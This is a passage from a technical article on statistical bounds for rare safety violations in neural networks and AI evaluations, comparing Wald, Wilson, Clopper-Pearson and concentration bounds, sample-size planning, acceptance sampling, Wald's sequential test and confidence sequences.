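A two-sided interval built from two one-sided tests is wider still, because error probability left unused in one tail can't be allotted to the other. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, show that inverting one two-sided test is less conservative than inverting two one-sided tests, each at half the level. This doesn't help a tester who needs only the upper bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*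 (2013) calculates how much exactness adds to interval length and required sample size.

### The Wald and Wilson intervals

The interval in most introductory textbooks, called the Wald interval, is the bell-curve interval with k/n in place of p in the standard error:

k/n ± z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n).

Here z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. In the example, the one-sided upper bound is 0.0058. The two-sided interval has a lower end of −0.0004, which is impossible for a probability. When k = 0, both terms are zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

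The interval can be too narrow even when k is well above zero. When a test shows few violations by luck, both the estimate and its estimated standard error are too low, so the margin is smallest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the 95% interval when p = 0.005. It rises with n to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592.

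Coverage drops because the interval after exactly one violation ends at about 2.96/n. At 592 trials this upper end falls just below p = 0.005, and from then on the interval misses p whenever there is exactly one violation, which has a probability of 15%. The same happens with two violations at 954 trials, where coverage falls from 94.8% to 85.2%.

Textbooks try to exclude such cases with rules, for instance that np should be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues collected the rules from 11 popular texts and found none of them reliable. Coverage can be as low as 87.5% when np is at least 5, however large n is, and as low as 92.6% when np is at least 10. A tester also could not check these conditions, since p is unknown.

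Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 repairs the main fault. For each candidate p, it uses the standard error that this p would imply, and it keeps the values for which k/n lies within z standard errors. The ends are the solutions of

(k/n − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n,

which are

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

For the example, the one-sided upper bound is 0.0075. When k = 0, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), which shrinks as n grows. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text written by language models, reports one condition in which Qwen3-7B had no such failures. The Wilson interval for that condition runs from 0 to 2.1%, whereas the Wald interval would have had zero width. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals because many of the rates it measures are close to zero.

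Okamoto's sharper bound comes from the same equation as Wilson's, with 2 ln(1/δ) in place of z². At the 95% level, this raises the multiplier from 2.71 to 5.99, which makes the bound guaranteed rather than approximate.

Wilson's interval does not guarantee its nominal coverage. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, report that with 100 trials its coverage drops to 83.8% at p = 0.002, and that a dip of this size persists however large n becomes, at values of p closer to zero. The dip occurs because the interval for one violation starts at about 0.18/n, so when p is just below that, a single violation puts the whole interval above p. This error overstates the violation probability, so it does not make a network look safer than it is. The one-sided upper bound falls short of its nominal coverage by less. When violations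 are rare and n is large, the nominal 95% bound is too low in at most about 6.7% of tests.

Agresti and Coull also propose a simpler fix, adding two violations and two clean trials to the data before applying the Wald formula. The coverage of the resulting two-sided 95% interval never falls below 92% for n above 10.

### One result, seven bounds

The table shows each method's bound for 3 violations in 1,000 trials. The last column gives the exact binomial probability of seeing 3 or fewer violations if p equaled the bound. This probability would be 5% for a perfectly calibrated 95% bound.

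| Method | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of 3 or fewer violations at that p |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0417 | 5 in 10¹⁵ |
| Bernstein, σ² = p(1 − p) | 0.0127 | 0.1% |
| Okamoto, sharper version | 0.0111 | 0.4% |
| Chernoff | 0.0094 | 1.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0077 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0.0075 | 5.9% |
| Wald | 0.0058 | 16% |

Hoeffding's bound is so large because it allows for a variance as high as that of a fair coin toss. A network with p = 0.0417 would have about 42 violations in 1,000 trials, and seeing only 3 would be extremely unlikely. Okamoto's and Bernstein's bounds use the right variance but approximate the shape of the tail. The Chernoff bound has the best exponent this kind of proof can give, and the remaining gap between it and Clopper-Pearson comes from using Markov's inequality.

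Wald's bound errs in the other direction. It excludes p = 0.006, even though a network with that violation probability would produce 3 or fewer violations in about 15% of such tests. Part of the error comes from the skew of the binomial distribution when p is small. In a two-sided interval, too few misses on one side can offset too many on the other, but this can't happen with a one-sided bound. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) cites this skew to explain why one-sided intervals can be harder to construct well. At p = 0.005 and n = 1,000, Wald's one-sided 95% bound is below p in 12.4% of tests, and Wilson's is below p in 4.0%.

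Some of these gaps shrink with more data. For 100 violations in 10,000 trials, the Wald bound is 0.0116 and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.0118, a difference that would rarely matter. The Hoeffding bound is 0.0222, still nearly twice as large.

### The dispute over normal approximations

People who evaluate language models disagree about whether to use Wald-type intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Miller was arguing mainly against publishing scores with no error bars. The method handles fractional scores, extends to questions that come in related groups, and gives a simple way to compare two models on the same questions.

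Bowyer and colleagues replied in 2025 that the method fails on small test sets, which are common because good questions are expensive. Their example is a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost about $2 million to build. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, fell short of their stated coverage, as Wald intervals did. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to theirs. At 100 questions, they found 92.5% coverage for Wald intervals, which is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated in 1998 for a uniform spread of rates.

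The two sides are closer than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Miller asks for a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works well with thousands. They decline to set a threshold because the number needed depends on the setting. They argue that the better intervals are as easy to compute and perform no worse on large sets, so nobody needs to decide whether n is big enough. That argument is sound for a single success rate.

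When violations are rare, even thousands of trials may be too few for the 95% Wald interval to be reliable. With p = 0.001 and 3,000 trials, the expected number of violations is 3, and the interval contains p about 80% of the time. The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues provides little evidence about this case, since only about 1% of its true rates were below 0.01.

Later work supports the case against Wald. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found Wald and basic bootstrap intervals the least accurate for text classifiers. In one of Anglin's examples, a classifier finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. Expressed as a miss rate, the Wald interval runs from 0.4% to 23.7% and the Wilson interval from 4.5% to 28.1%, so the Wald interval makes the classifier look better at both ends. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics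 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader simulation with samples of up to 100 and twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%. For nominal 95% intervals the results were:

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, and so do Bowyer and colleagues, who consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. The argument for this preference goes back to Agresti and Coull, who suggest that most people take "95%" to mean how often a method is right on average over many problems, rather than how often it is right at the least favourable p. Averaged over all values of p, Clopper-Pearson covers 96.5% of the time with 100 trials and Wilson 95.1%. Wilson's coverage falls below 90% for only 0.2% of the possible values of p.

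This is a good argument for a survey or an ordinary benchmark, but it is weaker for safety tests, because the 0.2% lies at the extremes, and a reliable network's violation probability should be at one of them. An average over all p from 0 to 1 gives almost no weight to the values a tester cares about. The lowest pass rate in Arawjo's simulation was 2%, so it could not detect the dip at p = 0.002. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) overstates Wilson's coverage by calling it near-nominal for as few as three runs of an agent, even at extreme success rates. If the true success rate is 6%, a Wilson interval from three runs contains it only when all three fail, which happens 83% of the time.

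### Which bound to use

The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the best choice for claiming that p lies below some limit, based on independent yes-or-no trials. Its coverage guarantee holds for every p, and it can be computed with one line of code. In the running example, this guarantee makes the bound only 3% larger than Wilson's.

Wilson's interval suits descriptive work, such as a table of failure rates for many models, where readers want a fair sense of the uncertainty and nobody will approve a system based on one entry. The Wald interval has no advantage over Wilson's for a single proportion, though using it does little harm when a test has produced hundreds of violations and hundreds of clean trials.

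Clopper-Pearson needs counts, so it can't be used with fractional scores. For these, the Chernoff bound with relative entropy is a good default, though an empirical Bernstein bound may be better if the scores vary little. Hoeffding's inequality is useful mainly for rough planning and for quantities that are awkward to treat exactly. For example, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an agent's success rate changes when a program randomly rewrites the code the agent works on. This change is a difference between two averages, and concentration bounds such as Hoeffding's and Chernoff's give an interval for it with a stated probability.

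The tester should choose how to compute the bound before seeing the results. If the tester computes several valid 95% bounds and reports the smallest, the reported bound may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

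## Choosing the number of samples before the test

The right choice of n depends on the purpose of the test. A tester may want to estimate p to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, or to within a fraction of p, such as 10%. Often the tester only needs to know whether p is below some limit. The number of trials needed for these goals can differ by a factor of a thousand.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many test miles self-driving cars need. The 275 million miles mentioned earlier are enough to show that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, provided it kills nobody during the test. Estimating its fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles if the rate is about the same as for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. If the car is 20% safer than human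 drivers, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report.

### Estimating p within a fixed margin

Hoeffding's limit of e^(−2nε²) on underestimates applies to overestimates too, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

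n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is 18,445. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials, about 1.84 million.

This formula gives more trials than necessary. The standard error is largest at p = 1/2, and under the bell-curve approximation, 1.96 standard errors equal the margin there when n = 1.96²/(4ε²), or 9,604. Because the approximation is not exact, this is slightly too few. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, finds that the true minimum is 9,651. Statisticians had widely thought an exact answer infeasible, since the guarantee has to hold for infinitely many values of p. Chen proved that coverage is always lowest at one of fewer than 2n + 4 values of p, all of which a computer can check.

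A fixed margin is of little use for rare failures if it is larger than p. If p = 0.0001 and the margin is 0.01, the tester could estimate zero without running the network and still be within the margin. In 18,445 trials the tester would expect about two violations, and could then conclude from the margin only that p is below about 0.01. A test of 299 trials with no violations supports the same claim, and this network would pass it 97% of the time. The longer test can support a much tighter bound than the fixed margin gives, since two violations in 18,445 trials give a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.00034.

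*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox for checking whether a network's outputs stay inside a permitted region, uses the same formula. One example requires p to be at most 0.001 and sets a margin of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence, which takes 3,800,452 samples. Because the margin equals the largest allowed p, the test can confirm the requirement only if no sample is a violation, and in that case 6,905 samples would have been enough at the same confidence. However, SAVER's inequality guarantees the margin for every size of region at once, so the tester may enlarge or shrink the region after seeing the results.

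### Estimating p within a fraction of itself

For a relative margin, the error allowed is εp. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to εp and solving for n gives

n = 1.96²(1 − p)/(pε²).

Rarer failures take more trials to estimate because p is in the denominator. Estimating p to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence takes about 3,500 trials when p = 0.1, 38,000 when p = 0.01, 384,000 when p = 0.001 and 3.84 million when p = 0.0001. These figures rely on the normal approximation. The Chernoff bound gives a guarantee without it, but requires roughly twice as many trials at p = 0.0001, or 7.6 million.

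The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* gives a geometric version of the same problem. It estimates the area of a shape by drawing a rectangle around it, picking random points in the rectangle and counting how many land in the shape. For a given relative margin of error, the number of points needed grows with the ratio of the rectangle's area to the shape's, because most points miss a small shape.

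When p is small, estimating it to within a fraction ε with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/ε)² violations, which is 96 for a margin of 20%, 384 for 10% and 1,537 for 5%. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which human drivers would cause 96 deaths. Kim and colleagues calculated that a standard error of 10% would take ten million runs. Being within 10% at 95% confidence takes 3.84 times as many.

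No fixed n can guarantee a relative margin for every p. If p is far below 1/n, the test will almost certainly find no violations, and an estimate of zero is wrong by 100%. Chen also treats a mixed criterion, which accepts an estimate that meets either a relative margin or a fixed one. If the tester accepts an error of 10% of p or 0.0001, whichever is larger, the hardest case is p = 0.001, where the two margins are equal. That case requires about 384,000 trials. Below that value, the fixed margin is easier to meet because the variance is smaller, and above it, the relative margin is easier to meet because violations are more common. The mixed criterion is a sensible target for most reports on rare failures, since few readers need to know whether p is 0.00002 or 0.00003.

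### Deciding whether p lies below a limit

A regulator or release team may need only a yes or no. The tester then fixes two numbers, n and c, and the network passes if it has at most c violations in n trials. Factories have long accepted or rejected batches of goods this way. The probability of passing is the binomial sum from the Clopper-Pearson equation for U, with p in place of U and c in place of k. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates this probability for a plan that allows up to 3 failures in 52 trials. Under that plan, a system passes with probability 98% if it fails 2% of the time, 50% if it fails 7% of the time, and 11.5% if it fails 12% of the time.

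Such a test can wrongly pass a network whose p is above the limit, and the confidence level controls this risk. It can also wrongly reject a network whose p is within the limit, and the zero-failure formula does not limit this risk. The power of the test is the chance that it passes a network with a given p within the limit.

With a limit of 0.001, δ = 0.05 and no failures allowed, the test needs n = 2,995 samples. A network with p = 0.0001 fails only a tenth as often as the limit allows, yet it passes this test only 74% of the time. A network with violation probability p passes a zero-failure test for the limit p₀ with probability close to δ^(p/p₀). To pass 90% of the time at δ = 0.05, it needs a p about 28 times smaller than the limit. A self-driving car that was 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatality.

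Allowing some failures raises the power, but n must also increase to keep bad networks from passing more often. Each plan below limits the chance of passing to 5% when p = 0.001. The first three use the smallest such n, and the last rounds it up slightly. The probabilities come from the exact binomial formula.

| Violations allowed | Trials | Passes if p = 0.0001 | Passes if p = 0.0003 | Passes if p = 0.0005 |
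|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 58% | 31% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 79% | 46% |
| 17 | 25,500 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

Allowing a single violation is usually worth the extra trials. It takes 58% more trials than the zero-failure test and cuts the chance of rejecting the network with p = 0.0001 from 26% to 8%. The network with p = 0.0005 fails half as often as the requirement allows, but a tester who wants it to pass reliably needs more than eight times as many trials as in the zero-failure test.

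The tester has to make these choices before the test. If the tester plans for no failures, sees one after 2,000 trials and then switches to the 4,742-trial plan, a bad network gets a second chance to pass.

Truett (2013), in the US defence testing guide *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, attributes many poor test plans to stating only one required level. At that level, the probabilities of passing and failing add up to one, so lowering either risk raises the other. In Truett's example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time and the budget covers 50 trials. A system that fails only 5% of the time passes with probability 28% if the plan allows one failure, and 54% if it allows two. Truett recommends stating two levels, one that should pass and one that should fail, with a tolerable risk for each.

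Two levels and two risks together determine n and c. Let p₀ be the level that should fail and p₁ the level that should pass, with error probabilities δ and β. NIST's pair of equations sets the pass probability to δ at p₀ and to 1 − β at p₁. They have no simple solution, but a computer can search for one, and the bell curve gives a rough answer:

n ≈ [z_δ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

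where z is 1.645 for an error probability of 5% and 1.28 for 10%. The squared gap in the denominator dominates the cost. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0005 the formula gives about 26,000 trials, close to the last row of the table. With p₁ = 0.0009 it gives about 820,000.

*Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) makes this kind of choice for batches of measuring instruments sold in Europe. It favours testing 88 instruments and accepting the batch if at most two are defective. By the binomial formula, a batch with 1% defects passes this test 94% of the time, and one with 7% defects passes 5% of the time. A small sample is enough because the two defect rates are so far apart.

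Computer scientists use the same method in statistical model checking, where they run a system many times to test whether the probability of some behaviour is above a threshold. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, call the gap between p₁ and p₀ the indifference region, because either answer is acceptable when p lies inside it. They warn that the approach works only for systems whose true probability is not close to the threshold. A network with p just below the limit may be acceptable, but showing this would take an impractical number of samples.

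When p is far from the limit, deciding whether it exceeds the limit can take far fewer samples than estimating it. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, where the limit is 0.1 and the true p is 0.3, their tool rejects the network after 4,246 samples. The estimation baseline described earlier uses over 55 million whatever p is. A fixed plan of fewer than 100 samples would separate 0.1 from 0.3 with 1% error on each side, but a tester could rely on it only if they already knew that p was not between those values. The tool works without that knowledge by trying wide gaps first and narrower ones later.

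Comparing two networks takes more trials than comparing one network with a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a standard sample-size calculation gave 796 responses per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 57%. For violation probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, the same kind of calculation gives about 47,000 trials per network, even though one probability is twice the other.

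### Planning when p is unknown

Most of these formulas need a value for p, which is what the test is meant to estimate. With a fixed margin, the tester can avoid guessing by using the worst case, p = 1/2, which gives the figure of 9,604. If p is certainly no more than 0.05, the tester can use 0.05 instead, which reduces the variance p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.0475 and the number of trials for a margin of 0.01 to about 1,825. Chen warns that the bell-curve formula can give much less confidence than intended when the largest plausible p is small, and provides an exact calculation for any range of values of p.

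For a relative margin, the worst case is instead the smallest plausible p, which needs the most trials. If p could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of trials is enough for every possible p.

A pilot run can narrow the range. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises estimating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin, because the pilot's estimate is uncertain. That margin can be huge when failures are rare. If a pilot of 1,000 trials finds one violation, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.000025 to 0.0056, so a 10% relative margin of error could require anywhere from about 69,000 to 15 million trials. A pilot of 10,000 trials with 20 violations is much more useful. Its estimate of 0.002 gives a sample size of 192,000 trials, and the lower end of its interval, 0.0012, gives 314,000, which is the safer number to plan for.

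The simplest course is to leave the pilot's trials out of the final count. If the tester chooses n after seeing them and then includes them, the total number of trials depends on the results, but the usual bounds assume that it does not. Methods that let the tester look at results along the way need different bounds.

To choose a plan, the tester can average each plan's power over the plausible values of p. Suppose earlier versions of a network suggest that p is 0.0001, 0.0003 or 0.0005, with equal probability. Using the table, the chance of passing the network is 46% for the plan that allows no failures, 75% for the plan that allows three, and 97% for the plan that allows 17. Whether the last plan is worth its 25,500 trials depends on the resources each trial requires and the consequences of rejecting a good network.

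If an existing test set fixes n, the tester can calculate what the test can detect. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench and no failures allowed, a model has at least a 90% chance of passing only if its p is below about 0.0002, although passing only gives an upper bound of 0.0057. When comparing models, the tester can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference that the test can reliably distinguish from noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example of Miller's in which drawing more answers per question reduced this effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, though drawing more answers does not reduce the variance between prompts.

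### Why the network's size does not matter

None of these formulas contains the number of weights in the network or the number of values in its input, because each trial either finds a violation or does not, and the distribution of k depends only on n and p. A method that checks every possible input would have to check about 10²³⁶ images for a small, 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, even if each pixel could only be black or white.

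The number of samples needed depends on the chosen margin and only a little on the system being tested. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used 3,800,452 samples for a toy network with four inputs and two layers of ten neurons, with a margin of 0.001. They used 38,005 for a classifier of handwritten digits, with a margin of 0.01, and 381 for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, with a margin of 0.1. Baluta and colleagues tested image classifiers on randomly altered copies of a picture. Under the same settings, their tool used an average of about 658,000 samples per picture for a network with 15 million hidden units and 664,000 for one with 32 million.

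The time for each trial still depends on the system. The 381 runs of the aircraft simulator took two hours, so reaching a margin of 0.01 would have taken more than eight days. On the large image classifiers, Baluta and colleagues report 0.003 seconds per sample, or about half an hour for each picture. If one trial is an hour-long task for a software agent, the shortest test for a limit of 0.001 takes 2,995 hours in total, although many trials can run in parallel.

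The input's dimension can also affect p itself. Suppose a network fails whenever every input coordinate lies in the lower half of its range, and the tester draws inputs uniformly. With ten coordinates, p is 1 in 1,024. With 30, it is about one in a billion, and a given relative margin requires about a million times as many trials. The formula for a fixed margin gives the same n in both cases, but a margin of 0.01 is too wide to distinguish either p from zero.

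Finally, n is independent of the network's size only for a single average over one input distribution. A tester who wants to know where a network fails has to estimate many probabilities. Suppose a tester must show that a driving controller has p below 0.001 in each of 50 combinations of road and weather, with at most a 5% chance that any of the 50 bounds is false. Each combination then needs 6,905 trials without a failure, or 345,250 in total. The number of combinations grows quickly as the tester adds conditions such as traffic, speed and time of day. Each retrained version of the network also needs its own trials.

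## Stopping the test as results come in

The bounds described so far assume that n does not depend on the results. They can fail badly if the tester watches the count and stops once the answer looks clear. But a tester who fixes n in advance has to run all n trials, even if the first few hundred are enough to answer the question.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

Suppose a network has p = 0.001, and a tester wants to show that p is below 0.001. The network has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no violations in 2,995 trials. It has the same chance if the test allows one violation in 4,742 trials, two in 6,294 or three in 7,752. If the tester tries these four tests in turn, adding trials to those already run each time the network fails, the network has about an 11% chance of passing one of them. If the tester keeps extending the test this way without limit, the network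 is certain to pass eventually.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example that amounts to tossing a coin. A system reaches its goal with probability p and otherwise reaches a dead end. The tester computes an interval for p and, if it is too wide, runs the system more times and computes another. Each interval would be valid if the number of runs had been chosen in advance, but here the results determine which interval the tester reports.

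The law of the iterated logarithm shows how bad this can get. The margin of an ordinary interval shrinks like c/√n for some constant c. Over an endless run, the estimate k/n keeps returning to a distance of about

√(2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n)

from p. Since ln ln n grows without limit, though very slowly, this distance eventually exceeds c/√n for any c. The estimate therefore strays from p by more than the margin infinitely often, and the probability that every interval in the series contains p is zero. Some stopping rules are certain to end on a false interval. One of them is to stop when the upper bound falls below a limit that p happens to equal.

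Kueffner and colleagues found this error in most earlier tools for statistical model checking of Markov decision processes, which model systems that depend partly on chance and partly on choices. The tools used the whole error budget δ every time they computed intervals, which invalidates their published proofs. The one exception, from 2019, divided δ among these computations, but a bug in its code made it do so incorrectly.

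Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the tools that use Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, because the inequality has so much slack. At 95% confidence, the two-sided Hoeffding margin is √(ln 40/(2n)). For p = 1/2, the estimate's recurring deviations from p reach about √(ln ln n/(2n)), by the law of the iterated logarithm. This exceeds the margin only when ln n is above 40, which means more than 10¹⁷ trials. Clopper-Pearson intervals have much less slack, and earlier work had already shown that, for some settings, recomputing them until they are narrow enough gives too many false results.

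The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a wider interval at every look. With five equally spaced looks, a bell-curve test that uses 1.96 standard errors raises a false alarm 14% of the time instead of 5%. Pocock's method brings this back to 5% by using 2.41 standard errors at every look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points reduced the amount of testing by 80%. Most of that reduction comes from accepting a wider interval, so a smaller fixed sample would have achieved about the same. The method also relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when violations are rare.

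Bayes' theorem gives the same credible bound whatever the reason for stopping, but it doesn't guarantee how often such bounds are right over repeated tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package that stops language-model evaluations using credible intervals, and warns that a test may end before a rare but important event has occurred. If a model's estimated performance is below 1%, the package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. The precaution is sensible, but the factor of five is an adjustable default that doesn't guarantee any error rate.

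### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, has no fixed sample size. The tester again chooses a level p₀ that should fail and a lower level p₁ that should pass, with an indifference region between them. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) uses the test in this form to decide whether a system's probability of some behaviour reaches a threshold. After each trial, the tester computes how much more probable the results so far would be under p₁ than under p₀:

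Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The network passes as soon as Λ reaches (1 − β)/δ and fails as soon as Λ drops to β/(1 − δ), where δ is the allowed chance of passing at p₀ and β the allowed chance of failing at p₁. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is then at least 19 times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. Adding up these sequences shows that a network with p = p₀ passes with probability of at most 1/19, or 5.3%. (With 20 as the upper threshold, the limit would be exactly 5%.)

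With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0001, each clean trial multiplies Λ by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so Λ reaches 19 after 3,270 clean trials. One violation multiplies Λ by 0.1, which takes about 2,557 more clean trials to offset. A network with a single violation therefore passes after 5,828 trials, provided the violation comes before trial 3,270. The network fails immediately if a second violation occurs within roughly the first 1,850 trials.

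The table compares Wald's test with the fixed plan that allows two violations in 6,294 trials and stops early if a third occurs. The figures for Wald's test come from modelling violations as a Poisson process, which is very accurate at these rates.

| | Fixed plan | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if p = 0.0001 | 97% | 98% |
| Passes if p = 0.001 | 5% | 5% |
| Average trials if p = 0.0001 | about 6,250 | about 4,200 |
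| Average trials if p = 0.001 | about 2,900 | about 2,500 |

Wald's test saves about a third of the trials on a good network and less on a bad one. If p is 0.0004, inside the indifference region, the test takes about 5,300 trials on average and passes the network a little more than half the time. The test has no maximum length, so a tester with a limited budget needs a rule for what to do if the budget runs out first.

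Language-model developers now also use Wald's test to decide when a model has answered the same question enough times to settle on the leading answer. On a set of mathematics problems, *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports accuracy 8.2 percentage points higher than picking the single best-scored answer, with 61.7% less sampling.

### Building a confidence sequence

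Wald's test gives a decision about two chosen levels. A tester who wants a bound on p at every moment needs a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it by the condition

P(p lies in Iₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Iₙ is the interval after n trials. An ordinary interval satisfies only the weaker condition that P(p lies in Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n separately.

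The simplest construction gives each n its own share of the error budget,

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

and uses an ordinary interval at confidence level 1 − δₙ. The proof takes two steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any interval is false is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. The intervals overlap heavily in the data they use, but the union bound holds for dependent events as well.

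*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses these shares with Hoeffding's inequality to test explanations of how a network works internally. The margin is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a single look. The increase is larger for rare violations. With the same shares in the zero-failure formula, a tester needs about 23,600 clean trials to show that p is below 0.001, nearly eight times the usual 2,995.

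Most of those looks are unnecessary. Suppose the tester looks only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 trials, and keeps doubling from there, giving the j-th look a share of 6δ/(π²j²). Then 8,000 clean trials are enough, because the share at that look is 0.0019, compared with about 5 in 10¹⁰ under the earlier schedule.

The shares can also shrink too fast. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the looks are equally spaced and each share is a fixed fraction of the last, the interval's width never approaches zero. For example, if the tester looks every 100 trials and halves the share each time, the Hoeffding margin stays above 0.058 however many trials are run.

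Shares that shrink too slowly are worse, because their sum is infinite and the proof fails. This happens in Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*. The method samples answers to one prompt until it can show that the per-prompt violation probability is above or below a limit. It uses the margin

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

which is supposed to hold for all n at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error share at a given n is δ/log₂(2n). At n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the shares are δ, δ/2, δ/3, δ/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The union bound therefore gives no guarantee even to a tester who looks only at those points. Mohandas attributes the margin to Howard and colleagues, but their theorem requires the shares to add up to at most δ.

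No proof could establish the claim in general, because if the violation probability is 1/2, a sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate is certain to fall outside the printed margin eventually. This could take an enormous number of samples, and Mohandas stops at 40, so the flaw probably had little effect on the experiments. The reported sample counts, however, don't match the printed rule. With a limit of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the rule cannot approve a prompt before 17 clean answers, yet the paper reports that all the easy prompts were approved after 9.3 answers on average. The experiments seem to have used a narrower margin than the printed one.

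### Stitching and betting

The union bound treats every look as a separate chance of error, even though the estimates after 1,000 and 1,001 trials are almost the same. This makes the error bounds wider than necessary, and stitching reduces the excess. Howard and colleagues divide the test into periods, for example each twice as long as the last, and give each period a share of δ. Within a period, they draw a straight line that the difference between observed and expected failures, k − np, crosses with probability no greater than that share, however often the tester looks. They then replace the joined lines with a smooth curve above them.

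The number of periods grows only like ln n, so the shares can shrink much more slowly as n increases. For yes-or-no trials, one version of the resulting margin is

0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.065, about one and a half times the margin for a single look. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can shrink faster than a constant times √(ln ln n/n). That rate is mostly of theoretical interest, according to *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), because sequences with a slightly slower rate tend to be narrower at practical sample sizes. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only when simplicity is vital. Another of their methods gives intervals at most twice as wide as a fixed-sample normal-approximation interval over five orders of magnitude in n.

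A tester who knows the minimum and maximum number of samples the test could use can get even tighter bounds. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs confidence sequences that stay close to the ordinary Chernoff bound throughout that range.

Betting methods start from a different idea. To test whether p could equal some value m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if p were m. After n trials the capital is

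Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m)),

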